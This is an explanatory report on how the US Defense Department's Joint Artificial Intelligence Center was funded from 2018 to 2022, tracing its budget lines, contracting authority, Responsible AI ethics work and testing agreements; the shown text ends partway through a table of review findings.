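# Funding of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018–2022

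## What the center was and how it was paid for

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, pronounced "jake") was the US Defense Department's central office for putting artificial intelligence to use. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan created it by memo on 27 June 2018, and the department merged it into a larger organization, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), in the first half of 2022. The center ran AI projects in areas such as helicopter maintenance and disaster relief, built shared tools for other military offices, and helped write the department's principles for the ethical use of AI. Its spending is harder to trace because its funding was part of another agency's budget from fiscal year 2020, and other agencies signed its contracts for most of its existence.

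### Why the department created it

Before the memo, in October 2016, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department's leaders, had already called for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, as GovAI's *JAIC* recounts. By 2018 the department had many AI projects but no central view of them. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, the center's first director, Lieutenant General John "Jack" Shanahan (no relation to the deputy secretary), put the number of projects with AI as their main focus at 511 in fiscal year 2018, and could not say whether they all served a common end (transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense*, 2021). Competition with China added urgency, and senators at the same hearing cited its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

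The center also had a model in Project Maven, which the department started in 2017 and which used AI to help analysts work through drone video and other intelligence. General Shanahan had run Maven for two years before he took over the JAIC. He told the senators that the new center could build on Maven's initial data, tools and infrastructure, and on its templates for contracting and testing.

Under the founding memo, the center was to take over Maven, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub*. However, the Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*, the budget document for Maven under its formal name, contains a separate request of $221.2 million for fiscal year 2020. Because General Shanahan's written statement listed Maven's work among the JAIC's early initiatives, it is easy to mistake Maven's money for the center's.

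### The mandate

According to a summary by the law firm Covington (2018), the memo gave the center the broad aim of speeding up the delivery of AI, spreading its effect across the department and coordinating the work already under way. In practice, the center had four jobs.

The center's main job was delivering projects. It ran "national mission initiatives" itself, each applying AI to a problem that several military services shared. The first two were predicting maintenance needs on H-60 helicopters and helping emergency responders with wildfires and hurricanes. In "component mission initiatives," a single service or agency took the lead and the JAIC helped with tools, advice and sometimes money. General Shanahan told senators that funding was one of the incentives he needed to bring the services in. Some of the center's appropriation could therefore go to projects that other organizations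 ran.

The center's second job was to build the data, reusable software and cloud services that those projects shared. These became a platform called the Joint Common Foundation.

The JAIC's budget does not show what the department as a whole spent on AI, because the center was meant to coordinate the larger projects, not fund them. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the JAIC would oversee almost all AI efforts in the services and defense agencies, except projects under $15 million. ExecutiveGov's *DoD Establishes New Joint Center to Advance AI Tech* adds that the threshold was annual. General Shanahan said in his written statement that the center would control neither the execution nor the funding of the larger projects, but would press their managers to use common tools, test rigorously and share lessons. When Senator Martin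 Heinrich asked him, nine months after the memo, whether this was happening, he answered that it was "not fully in place yet".

The last job was governance, including ethics. In 2019 the center worked with the Defense Innovation Board on the ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020.

In March 2019 the JAIC had a staff of 30, on loan from the military services and other parts of the department, and it expected no permanent positions until fiscal year 2020. People on loan often stay on their home organization's payroll, so the center's first year probably cost more than its own budget shows.

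### Its place in the department

The JAIC began under the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), Dana Deasy. General Shanahan led it until June 2020, Nand Mulchandani served as acting director that summer, and Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over in October.

Congress then raised the center's rank. Section 232 of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2021 had the director report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense instead of the CIO, as Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) attributes this change to the creation of the CDAO in December 2021, but the law had made it almost a year earlier.

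Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the CDAO on 8 December 2021, opened it on 1 February 2022 and set 1 June as the date for full operation. The CDAO combined the JAIC with three other offices: the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists; the office of the Chief Data Officer; and the office behind Advana, the department's data analytics platform. Hicks's memo, *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (Department of Defense, 2022), gave the new chief control of the JAIC's people and resources from 1 February. Fiscal year 2022 had eight months left, so the CDAO managed much of the money Congress provided for the JAIC that year.

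In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. In November 2026 it renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, under Cameron Stanley. Existing programs were to continue, but *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that there is less public information about the office's leaders and structure.

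### How money reached the center

Federal money passes through several stages, so a dollar figure for the JAIC means little without knowing which stage it comes from. The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.

The President first sends Congress a *request*. Congress then passes two kinds of law. The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, is an *authorization*, which sets rules and permits spending up to stated amounts but provides no money. An *appropriation* provides the money, and the authorized amounts do not bind the lawmakers who write it. The department then *transfers* the funds to the organization that holds the budget line, and that organization, or another acting for it, commits them by *contract*.

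The amount can change after the request. For fiscal year 2020, the department requested $208.8 million in research money for the JAIC, but the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021) lists $183.8 million as the "actual" figure for the same line. Even the "actual" figure measures authority to commit funds, not the amount contractors received.

From fiscal year 2020, the JAIC's money was in the budget of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing and communications. The budget papers call this a "functional transfer" from the CIO to DISA, but the center remained under the CIO. In March 2019, the month of those papers, General Shanahan testified as an official of the CIO's office. The JAIC's spending records are therefore filed under DISA, although DISA did not direct its work.

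Congress also limits what money can be spent on. *Research money* (research, development, test and evaluation, or RDT&E) pays for designing, building and testing new systems, and an office normally has two years to commit it. *Operating money* (operation and maintenance) pays for civilian staff, services and running costs, and an office normally has one year to commit it. Software doesn't fit neatly into either category, because programmers keep developing it while people use it. In fiscal year 2021 the department therefore gained a *software pilot account*, Budget Activity 8 within the research appropriation, which can pay for developing, buying and running software.

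For fiscal year 2022, the department requested $186.6 million of the JAIC's research money in the new account and only $10.0 million in the old one. Looking only at the old account would therefore give the false impression that the center's budget had collapsed. Because the new account may pay running costs, the "research" figures for 2022 are also not fully comparable with those for 2020.

### Reading a budget exhibit

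The department explains each line of its request in a document called a budget exhibit. The JAIC's first exhibit under the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), is eight pages long. Its main entries follow.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Program element 0604532K | The code of the budget line, which stays the same from year to year; the K stands for DISA |
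| R-1 line 196 | The line's position in that year's list, which changes |
| Appropriation 0400, Budget Activity 7 | Research money for defense-wide organizations, in the category for operational systems |
| Project JA1 | The only project in the line |
| FY2018 and FY2019: 0.000 | No money in this line in those years |
| FY2020: 208.834 | The request, in millions of dollars |
| FY2021 to FY2024: 34.134 a year | Planning figures |
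| Performing activity: "TBD" | No contractor or place of work yet |
| Other program funding: "N/A" | No related budget lines listed |

The zeros do not mean that the center had no money before fiscal year 2020, because under the founding memo, selected projects were to receive fiscal 2018 funds immediately. The planning figures were also unreliable as forecasts. For fiscal year 2021, Congress provided $137.1 million in this line, four times the figure in the exhibit.

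The "N/A" in the JAIC's exhibit does not prove that the center had no operating money. The exhibit for another DISA program, a logistics system, lists $14.7 million of operating money in the same space. A full count therefore has to include the separate budget books for operating money.

The larger weakness is the lack of detail. The text describes a planned cyber defense initiative at length and mentions maintenance and disaster work, but gives no cost for any of them. A single entry, "Product Development", covers the whole $208.8 million, with an expected award date of March 2020. The measures of success are headings such as time, money and fidelity, without targets. From this document alone, Congress could see how much the department wanted for the JAIC and roughly why, but not how the center would divide the money.

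### Who could sign the contracts

An appropriation gives an office money to spend but not the authority to sign contracts. In the US government, only a contracting officer, an official with specific written authority delegated from the head of an agency, can commit public money to a contract. An office without that authority has to describe what it needs, send the funds to an organization that has contracting officers, and wait for them to hold the competition and award the contract.

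The JAIC worked this way from the start. In March 2019 General Shanahan told the Senate that he had the authorities he needed, but said he might return in a year and "make a different case". He did so in May 2020, when he called for acquisition powers. The center was then relying on the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, and on others. The Potomac Officers Club's *JAIC Director Calls for Acquisition Powers to Deliver AI Products Efficiently* reports that he thought such workarounds would not be good enough for the next two years.

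Congress responded in the same law that changed the center's reporting line. Section 808, which AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808* reproduces, ordered the Secretary of Defense to delegate to the JAIC's director the contracting powers of an agency head. The provision began in the House bill, and the Senate agreed to it after edits. It came with conditions:

- The director could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts under this authority, in fiscal years 2021 to 2025.
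- The department had to send Congress a plan and then wait 30 days before using the authority.
- The center would get an acquisition executive and at least 10 full-time staff, whom the department had to find among its existing employees.
- By 15 March 2022 the department had to demonstrate a working capability that it had acquired in this way.
- The authority to sign new contracts would end on 1 October 2025.

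The $75 million was a limit on what the director could sign for and added nothing to the center's budget. C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon’s AI center* (2020) reported that the bill "would authorize a maximum of $75 million", which a reader could take for a grant. The limit was little more than half of the center's research money for fiscal year 2021, so even if the JAIC had made full use of its new contracting authority, it would have needed other agencies to contract for much of the rest.

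The JAIC had little time to use the authority. The under secretary in charge of acquisition conferred it in a memo of 31 August 2021, eight months after the law and five months before the CDAO took over. Work already under way stayed with the offices handling it. On 21 September, an Army contracting office at Rock Island, Illinois, was still handling the JAIC's agreements for testing and evaluating AI, according to a notice in SAM Daily (2021). Companies had submitted so many proposals by March that the Army postponed the awards until late November.

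The CDAO inherited the authority and its limits. According to a timeline in *Welcome*, a set of CDAO slides for contractors, the office's own procurement staff became operational on 30 November 2023, eighteen months after the JAIC ceased to exist. Most of the JAIC's contracts are therefore likely to appear in federal records under the Army, the General Services Administration or another buyer, and a search for the JAIC as the contracting office will miss them.

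## How much money the center received each year

From fiscal year (FY) 2020 to FY2022, the JAIC had about $137 million to $184 million a year in research money. Its operating money is harder to find, but probably brought the yearly total to between $200 million and $250 million. For FY2018 and FY2019, DISA's research budget lists no money for the center.

Most of these figures come from the yearly budget books of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). Each book gives the new request and restates the figures for the two previous years, so comparing successive books shows what Congress changed and what the department later revised. The first request is in DISA's March 2019 exhibit. Later figures are in its *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020), *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021) and *Department of Defense Fiscal Year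 (FY) 2023 Budget Estimates* (2022).

Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. "No figure" marks a cell that none of these sources fills.

| Year | Kind of money | Requested | Provided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2018 | Not known | None; the request predates the center | No figure | None |
| FY2019 | Not known | None; the request predates the center | No figure | None |
| FY2020 | Research | 208.834 | 183.834 | DISA's 2019 exhibit; DISA's FY2021 book |
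| FY2020 | Operating | No figure | About 58, inferred | The director's total of 242, less research |
| FY2021 | Research | 132.058 | 137.058, later restated as 128.239 | DISA's FY2022 book; DISA's FY2023 book |
| FY2021 | Operating | No figure | No figure | None |
| FY2022 | Research, old line | 10.033 | 148.447, not labeled as enacted | DISA's FY2022 book; DISA's FY2023 book |
| FY2022 | Research, software pilot account | 186.639 | No line shown | DISA's FY2022 book; DISA's FY2023 book |
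| FY2022 | Operating, outside the pilot account | No figure | No figure | None |

The table shows that the JAIC's research money was below $200 million every year, and that its highest total for money in hand was $242 million, in FY2020. These figures don't support the common description of its budget as "several hundred million dollars a year". "Several hundred million" fits the research money for all three years together, which was $469 million, or $461 million with the lower figure for FY2021.

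### FY2018 and FY2019: money outside DISA's budget

The center had no budget line of its own until October 2019, fifteen months after it was created. Until then, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer held its money. The President had sent Congress the budget requests for fiscal years 2018 and 2019 before the center existed, so the department must have funded it at first with money planned for other purposes.

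The first visible figure, $208.8 million, appeared in the FY2020 request because of the transfer from the CIO to DISA. Without the CIO's figure for FY2019, it is unclear how much of that money was new, so the request could represent rapid growth or very little.

The most likely place to find the missing amounts is Volume 3 of the department's defense-wide research books, which covers the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the CIO's parent organization. The money may not be listed under the JAIC's name, though.

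### FY2020: a cut of $25 million

For FY2020 the department requested $208.834 million in research money. Congress cut $25 million, or 12 percent, which left $183.834 million. DISA's FY2021 budget book lists the cut as a "Congressional general reduction" and gives no reason. Because the JAIC's line contained only one project, the cut cannot be traced to specific work. Every later book gives the same figure of $183.834 million.

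The center's director gave a higher total for the year, $242 million, which is about $58 million more than the research money. The difference was most likely operating money. This is plausible because the department's plans for FY2022 included $72.7 million that had previously been operating money.

The $58 million is still an inference, based on the assumption that the director's total reflected the cut. If the total was based on the original request, the remainder would be only $33 million. DISA's FY2020 operating budget would settle the question.

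### FY2021: a small addition and a later revision

The department requested $132.058 million in research money for FY2021, and Congress added $5 million, for a total of $137.058 million. The addition was probably for mapping and location analysis, because DISA's next budget book lists a one-time cost of exactly $5 million in FY2021 for a "geo-analytics effort".

DISA's FY2023 book gives $128.239 million for FY2021, which is $8.8 million less than the $137.058 million in the previous year's book. The exhibit has rows for money that the department moves to other programs and for the share that it must pass to small-business research, but both are blank. It also wrongly lists $128.239 million as the previous budget's figure, so the adjustment appears as zero and the change is visible only by comparing the two books. The higher number is the better measure of what Congress provided, and the lower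 one is probably closer to what the center could use.

The total request for FY2021 was reportedly $290 million, which is hard to reconcile with the exhibits. Subtracting the research request leaves $158 million, more than twice the $72.7 million in operating money planned for the following year. Either the department intended to cut the center's operating money by more than half within a year, or the $290 million included funds beyond the JAIC's own research and operating accounts. The figure is therefore a poor basis for describing the center's budget.

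### FY2022: the move to the software pilot account

The department requested a total of $196.672 million for the JAIC in FY2022. It had moved most of the center's money to the software pilot account, so the request for the JAIC's old research line fell to $10.033 million. DISA's FY2022 budget book lists the other $186.639 million in the software pilot account under the same program code.

That total is not an increase in research money over FY2021 either, because only part of the pilot account's money came from the old research line:

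| Part of the pilot account request | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Moved from the old research line | 106.434 |
| Moved from operating money | 72.724 |
| Added for COVID-19 work | 8.040 |
| Technical adjustment | −0.559 |
| Total | 186.639 |

Without the former operating money, the request was $123.9 million, about 10 percent less than the $137 million Congress had provided for research the year before. The full request of $197 million was more than 40 percent above the previous year's research funding only because it included the former operating money.

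The exhibit also lists the $72.724 million and the $106.434 million under headings that begin "FY 2021", although the text below them describes work in FY2022. The $106.434 million cannot be the research money for FY2021, because Congress had provided $137.058 million for that year.

The department planned to spend the $72.7 million mainly on outside help with program management, data, testing and protection against foreign intelligence, and on cloud services for the Joint Common Foundation, the center's shared AI platform. Its list of planned spending does not include salaries for the JAIC's own civilian staff. Some operating money may therefore have stayed outside the pilot account, in which case the full request was more than $196.7 million.

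### What the center had in FY2022

By April 2022 the arrangement had changed again. DISA's FY2023 budget book puts the JAIC's FY2022 money, $148.447 million, back in the old research line and no longer shows a JAIC line in the pilot account. The pilot account continued, since DISA's command and control system still had a line there.

The book does not explain the move or label the $148.4 million as the enacted amount. For FY2020 and FY2021, the department had recorded Congress's changes in the rows meant for them. This time those rows are blank, and a single "budget year adjustment" of $138.4 million covers the difference. The change seems to have been specific to the JAIC, because several neighboring DISA programs kept exactly the amounts the department had requested.

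The new figure is $48.2 million, or about a quarter, below the full request of $196.7 million. But the old research line does not normally pay for running costs, so the $72.7 million of operating money may have gone back to the operating account when the JAIC left the pilot. If so, the new figure should be compared with the $123.9 million requested for research, which it exceeds by $24.5 million.

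The second reading fits the rules on what each kind of money can buy, and would put the center's total at about $221 million. Confirming it would require the FY2022 appropriation and DISA's operating budget for that year. Until then, $148.4 million is best treated as the research money shown for FY2022, not as proof that Congress cut or increased the center's funding.

The budget line is zero for every year from FY2023 through FY2027. The department attributed this to the JAIC's move to the CDAO, so the zeros reflect a transfer rather than the end of the work. Later funding is in the CDAO's budget, but the totals there are not comparable with the JAIC's because the CDAO also took in three other offices.

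### Plans that changed, and a pledge of $1.5 billion

In March 2019, the Defense Department projected $34.134 million a year for JAIC research. In February 2020, it requested almost four times that amount for FY2021 and planned to increase annual funding to $154.8 million by FY2025.

| Year | Plan of March 2019 | Plan of February 2020 | Position in April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2021 | 34.134 | 132.058 | 128.239 |
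| FY2022 | 34.134 | 128.049 | 148.447 |
| FY2023 | 34.134 | 136.045 | 0, moved to the CDAO |
| FY2024 | 34.134 | 145.045 | 0, moved to the CDAO |
| FY2025 | Not given | 154.755 | 0, moved to the CDAO |

The table gives research money in millions of dollars. The FY2021 request was $97.9 million higher than an earlier plan. The department justified the increase in one sentence, as a way to speed up the delivery of AI algorithms and upgrade AI capabilities for the military services. In the same book, the department also describes the request as a decrease of $51.8 million, because it was lower than the amount for FY2020.

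In July 2021 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin pledged $1.5 billion for the JAIC over five years. That averages $300 million a year, well above any annual figure in the center's budget exhibits. The February 2020 plan included an average of $141 million a year for research from FY2022 to FY2025. Adding operating money at the FY2022 level brings the average to about $214 million, so the pledge implied a budget about 40 percent larger.

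The JAIC's published budget exhibits contained no schedule for spending the pledged $1.5 billion. The FY2022 request, sent to Congress two months before the pledge, left the later years blank for the JAIC and for DISA's other research programs. The department requested $196.7 million for FY2022, so it would have needed to spend an average of $326 million in each of the next four years to reach the total.

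The JAIC closed before Austin's five-year pledge could be tested. If FY2022 counts as the first year, the center's research line held $148.4 million that year, a tenth of the pledged sum, and then closed. The CDAO may have spent as much or more on the same work, but its budget also covered the department's data and analytics offices, so counting all of its spending would overstate how much of the pledge the department kept.

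### What the department planned to buy

Most of the text in the exhibits is about the mission initiatives. The department renamed most of these initiatives in 2021, so a reader who searches for the original names may wrongly conclude that the work stopped.

| Original name | Name in 2021 | Planned uses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Maintenance | Joint Logistics Operations | Forecasting engine failures in aircraft |
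| Humanitarian Assistance and Disaster Relief | Threat Reduction and Protection | Mapping fires and floods, assessing damage, search and rescue |
| Cyber Sense-making | Joint Information Warfare | Detecting intruders on military networks; later, messaging and influence operations |
| Joint Warfighting | Joint Warfighting Operations | Combining battlefield data, identifying and tracking targets, wargaming |
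| Warfighter Health | Warfighter Health | Faster disability decisions, medical imaging, suicide prevention |
| Intelligent Business Automation | Business Process Transformation | Automating routine office work |

The emphasis moved toward combat. In the FY2020 plans, the two initiatives already under way, maintenance and disaster relief, came first. By FY2022 the longest entry was for warfighting, with products for developing targets, precision targeting and processing sensor data on board the MQ-9 Reaper drone. The exhibits do not divide the money among the initiatives, so the length of a description is weak evidence of spending.

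DISA's FY2022 book uses almost the same project description for both the $10.0 million planned in the old line and the $106.4 million planned in the pilot account. DISA's next book repeats it for the $148.4 million. Because the department justified three very different amounts with one list of projects, the list doesn't show what any of them would buy.

Only a few of the center's activities have separate amounts. Besides the $5 million for geo-analytics, the FY2022 request included $7.5 million, after the technical adjustment, for a system to forecast the effects of COVID-19 for military commands. The department also reported saving $4.009 million by handing two maintenance products, including an engine model for H-60 helicopters, to Army units. That saving matches, to the nearest thousand dollars, the drop between FY2021 and FY2022 that the department had already planned in February 2020,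 so it may reflect an earlier budget decision rather than a measured cost of the two products. None of the four years' exhibits lists a separate amount for ethics.

### The center's share of Pentagon AI spending

The JAIC controlled a minority of the department's AI money. The department requested $874 million for AI in FY2022, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The JAIC's $196.7 million was about 23 percent of that, or 14 percent without the former operating money.

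These percentages only indicate scale, because the $874 million may not include the JAIC's budget. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the department's AI efforts belonged mainly to its science and technology budget and revolved around the JAIC. But that budget covers Budget Activities 1 to 3, for research and early development, and the JAIC's lines were in Activities 7 and 8.

For FY2020, the Defense Department requested $221.2 million for Project Maven alone, slightly more than it requested in research money for the whole center.

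## What can be traced to AI ethics and Responsible AI

The JAIC's research exhibits for FY2020 to FY2022 list no separate amount for AI ethics. The center had an ethics team, a training program, a test office and, in its last months, an agreement for buying AI testing. Published accounts describe this work, which the department calls Responsible AI, but rarely give its cost.

### Why the budget gives no figure for ethics

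The later exhibits kept the format of the first, with one project and one contract entry, even after the money was available. In April 2022, DISA (2022) still listed the contractor for the center's FY2021 money as "TBD", although the award date in the same row had passed thirteen months earlier. The software pilot account has the same format, with a single "TBD" entry covering all $186.6 million in the Defense Information Systems Agency's FY2022 book.

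The exhibit's format would have allowed the department to list the JAIC's testing or ethics work separately. The same book divides another program in the pilot account, a command and control system, into dozens of entries, some as small as $5,000, with a subtotal of $6.0 million for testing.

The 2019 exhibit from the Defense Information Systems Agency includes a general statement that the center will lead in AI that is "safe, ethical, and secure". The department wrote this eleven months before it adopted its ethical principles and repeated it unchanged in the books for FY2022 and FY2023. The statement is therefore not evidence of funding for putting the principles into practice.

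Ethics spending is more likely to appear in operating money, because an ethics office spends mainly on people. But the department did not give a price for the testing help in its $72.7 million plan for FY2022. Civilian salaries would be in DISA's operating budget, which could still include a separate amount for ethics.

The research exhibits list only the total, so any percentage for ethics spending needs a separate source. The percentage also depends on which total is used. For example, a hypothetical $5 million spent on ethics in FY2020 would have been 2.7 percent of the center's research money but 2.1 percent of the $242 million its director gave as the full budget.

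### Who drafted the principles, and who paid

The Defense Innovation Board drafted the Pentagon's AI ethics principles in 2019. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020 and gave the JAIC the job of coordinating their implementation. The table summarizes each principle, and the last column illustrates what the principle could require for a tool that forecasts helicopter engine failures.

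| Principle | What the department committed itself to | Possible requirement for the engine tool |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | A named officer answers for the decision to keep an aircraft flying |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Developers check whether forecasts are worse for units with poorer maintenance records |
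| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation | An auditor can find out which data and which version of the software produced a warning |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life | Testers examine the tool again before anyone uses it on a different engine |
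| Governable | Systems do what their designers intended, and people can shut them off if they behave in unintended ways | Mechanics can turn the tool off and return to fixed inspection dates |

Press coverage does not always report these terms accurately. FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* lists "ethical" instead of "equitable", which leaves out the one principle that deals with bias.

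Drafting the principles probably cost the JAIC little. The board was a separate advisory body, and the JAIC's staff in early 2019 were on loan, so other organizations may have paid many of the staff who worked with the board. The Secretary's decision to adopt the principles needed no program budget. The JAIC's own appropriation mattered mainly for implementing them, and other offices shared that work.

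### The ethics team and its training program

The JAIC hired an AI ethics policy team, headed by Alka Patel, in February 2020, according to FedScoop. The Defense Department also set up an AI ethics subcommittee with members from many offices, and the subcommittee met twice in March. Route Fifty reported in *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020) that in August the center wanted to expand the team, which by then led a department-wide working group on Responsible AI.

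None of these accounts gives the size of the team. A September 2021 organization chart (JAIC, 2021) lists Responsible AI and Test and Evaluation as separate units, also without staff numbers. The chart is good evidence that the center still had a separate unit for ethics nineteen months after the first hires, but it doesn't show whether the team had grown.

The team's best-documented product is the Responsible AI Champions pilot of 2020, a course meant to train staff to promote the principles in their ordinary jobs. It resembled a program at Microsoft. MeriTalk reported that 15 people completed the nine-week course, which Patel directed. Participants came from areas such as human resources, acquisition, budgeting and the mission initiatives. Instead of attending lectures, they considered how the principles applied to their own work.

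MeriTalk reported that the pilot's 15 graduates came from across the JAIC. At the launch, FedScoop had described trainees from across the department, but MeriTalk's later account is more reliable on this point because it draws on an interview with Patel after the course. She said the intention was to extend the training to the whole department.

No account gives the cost of the course, which was probably mostly staff time, some of it possibly a contractor's. Hypatia Project's *Setting the Standard for AI Ethics at the JAIC* congratulates "our Director of Cybersecurity" for representing the Joint Common Foundation in the pilot and developing training materials. If that person worked under a contract for that platform, the JAIC paid for part of its ethics training with money that any budget would classify as cloud or software work. The notice is weak evidence of this arrangement because it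 is short and comes from a participant.

### Ethics in contracts and testing

The JAIC's first request for proposals for the Joint Warfighting initiative also included the principles in the statement of work, which sets out what a contractor must do. A spokesman told FedScoop that the policy team would advise on them throughout acquisition and development. But the center did not publish the request, declined to share its guidance to contractors, and had not yet issued general guidance on applying the principles. These accounts therefore don't show whether the clause required specific tests or only named the five principles.

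A contract clause that requires a company to document its data or test for bias has no separate price. The company includes the work in its overall bid, and the government pays for it as part of the product. Some spending on ethics will therefore never appear under that name, however detailed the budget.

The test office had to turn the principles into something engineers could check. Its chief, Jane Pinelis, said in August 2020 that the center had bought "a couple of test harnesses", software that lets a vendor submit an AI model and receive results. She said the center collected ethical requirements at the start, along with those of users and security staff, and continually returned them to the developers.

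By October 2021 the work had spread across many organizations. In *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, her slides for a public talk, Pinelis (2021) listed the JAIC alone for a framework on testing Responsible AI. She listed it with DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, for research on the subject, and with four other organizations for the test harness. The slides contain no dollar figures. Because other organizations shared the work, even a complete account of the JAIC's spending would miss part of what the department spent on the same tools.

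In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum, "Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense". It reaffirmed the department's five AI ethics principles, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The memo was an instruction from the department's second-highest official, but it could not appropriate money, so offices had to pay for the work from funds they already had or request more.

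### Does the testing agreement count as ethics spending?

In February 2022 the JAIC made an award under its new purchase agreement for AI testing to a team led by the nonprofit Noblis, with Calypso AI and i3. The agreement is the closest the center came to a large Responsible AI contract, so any total for ethics spending depends heavily on whether AI testing is counted.

A blanket purchase agreement sets terms with approved suppliers in advance, and offices then place separate orders under it. The *ceiling* is the most that all the orders together may cost. The government commits money only when an office places an order, so it may spend very little even when the ceiling is high. Noblis' *Test & Evaluation (T&E) for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* gives neither a ceiling nor an amount spent.

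Whether the agreement counts as funding for AI ethics depends on whether it is classified by its services or its aims. Pinelis listed 15 categories of service, including preparing data sets, testing algorithms, simulating attacks on AI systems and managing projects. None is named for ethics. However, the aims she listed included evaluating algorithms for "characteristics of responsible, trusted AI", such as transparency and explainability.

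A narrow count includes only work that checks for those characteristics, while a broad count includes every order, because the "reliable" principle requires testing for safety, security and effectiveness. In a hypothetical order, an Army office spends $2 million on testing an image-recognition system under an agreement with a $100 million ceiling, and $200,000 of that spending goes to finding out whether operators can understand the system's output. The narrow count would include $200,000, and the broad count would include the full $2 million.

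| Measure | Amount in the example |
|---|---|
| Ethics spending, narrow count | $0.2 million |
| Ethics spending, broad count | $2 million |
| Spending from the JAIC's budget | None, because the Army paid |
| Ceiling | $100 million |

For the real agreement, ethics spending is an unknown part of the orders under the narrow definition and their full value under the broad one. The narrow count better measures what the ethical principles added, since the department would have had to test its AI for effectiveness without them. The broad count is a defensible measure of the cost of meeting the principles. Neither definition justifies reporting the ceiling as ethics spending.

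The orders also cannot all be attributed to the JAIC, because the military services could use the agreement too, and the award came in the month when the CDAO took control of the center's resources. Finding actual spending requires adding up the individual orders, whichever office paid for them.

### The 2022 pathway and the problem of vague principles

The department's "Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway", published in June 2022, assigned specific tasks to offices across the department, including work on contract requirements, risk management and international norms. It was the most detailed plan for applying the principles until then, but it came too late for the JAIC to carry out, so its costs belong to the CDAO and the other assigned offices.

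Later that year, CSET argued that the five principles were "not sufficient" to guide development, purchasing and operations. It objected that some of them combine several ideas. "Governable", for example, covers both whether a system does its job and whether an operator can shut it off, which an engineer would test separately. CSET also objected that the principles included accuracy, robustness, explainability, interpretability and privacy only implicitly at best. It recommended keeping "responsible" and "traceable" as distinctly military terms and otherwise drawing on definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency.

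The criticism applies to spending as well as wording. A contracting officer cannot easily buy "governable" AI or check that a company has delivered it, but can buy a test of whether an operator can shut a system off within a stated time. The department's Inspector General had raised a related concern in a 2020 audit, which found that the JAIC still had work to do on governance standards.

The closest the department came to a reply was in August 2020, two years before CSET's paper, when Pinelis told a government technology conference that the ethical requirements were "very qualitative" and that her office had to translate them into something objective and quantifiable for each product, Route Fifty reported. On this view, the principles are deliberately general, and each system's test plan should set the precise requirements. There is a good case for this approach because, as CSET also notes,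 an acceptable error rate depends on whether the system recommends supplies or helps to use lethal force. The principles therefore could not include a single rate for every system.

That answer works only if the test plans exist. In October 2021, twenty months after the department adopted the principles, Pinelis still listed Responsible AI among the "unsolved" challenges in testing. She had said in 2020 that the department would not move toward broader uses of AI until it knew how to measure and test for the principles. Yet in its FY2022 request of May 2021, the department already planned to begin handing over targeting products to military users. Handing over a product does not mean it was used in combat, and individual projects may have had adequate tests. But the department was moving ahead with plans for military use without a finished general method for checking the principles.

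### What remains in 2026

The department still refers to the principles, at least by name. An undated vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, lists experience with the "DoW AI Ethical Principles" as a qualification. "DoW" stands for Department of War, a name the Defense Department has used since September 2025, so the notice is no older than that. The notice does not spell out the principles, so it does not show whether all five still apply in their 2020 form.

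The notice also mentions "Responsible AI Guidelines", as well as Responsible AI meetings and working groups within the department and between agencies. The job is for an AI risk and ethics specialist, who would look for bias, data tampering and model failures, develop ways to measure risks, and report to leaders. The department has a standard code for this type of work, which suggests it sees the role as more than a single temporary post.

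The notice names the principles, but that is no evidence that the staff and tools the JAIC paid for are still in place. The vacancy is at the War Media Activity, the department's media organization, not at the CDAO (now the Super Intelligence Office), and the notice does not mention the Champions course, the test harnesses or the testing agreement.

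## What reviewers found the money had achieved

None of the four main reviews of the JAIC, published between 2019 and 2022, measured whether its projects were worth their cost. The reviewers mostly examined plans, authority and record-keeping, and found serious gaps in all three. The only evidence on results is a few figures for individual projects.

### The tests the center set for itself

The center's FY2020 budget exhibit listed time, money, realism, fidelity and transition to users as measures of success but set no targets. The department also gave the center the broader tasks of writing a framework for governing AI and spreading the use of AI across the department. The table gives the closest published result for each measure and task.

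| Test | Closest published result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Launch dates for some tools | Time saved by users |
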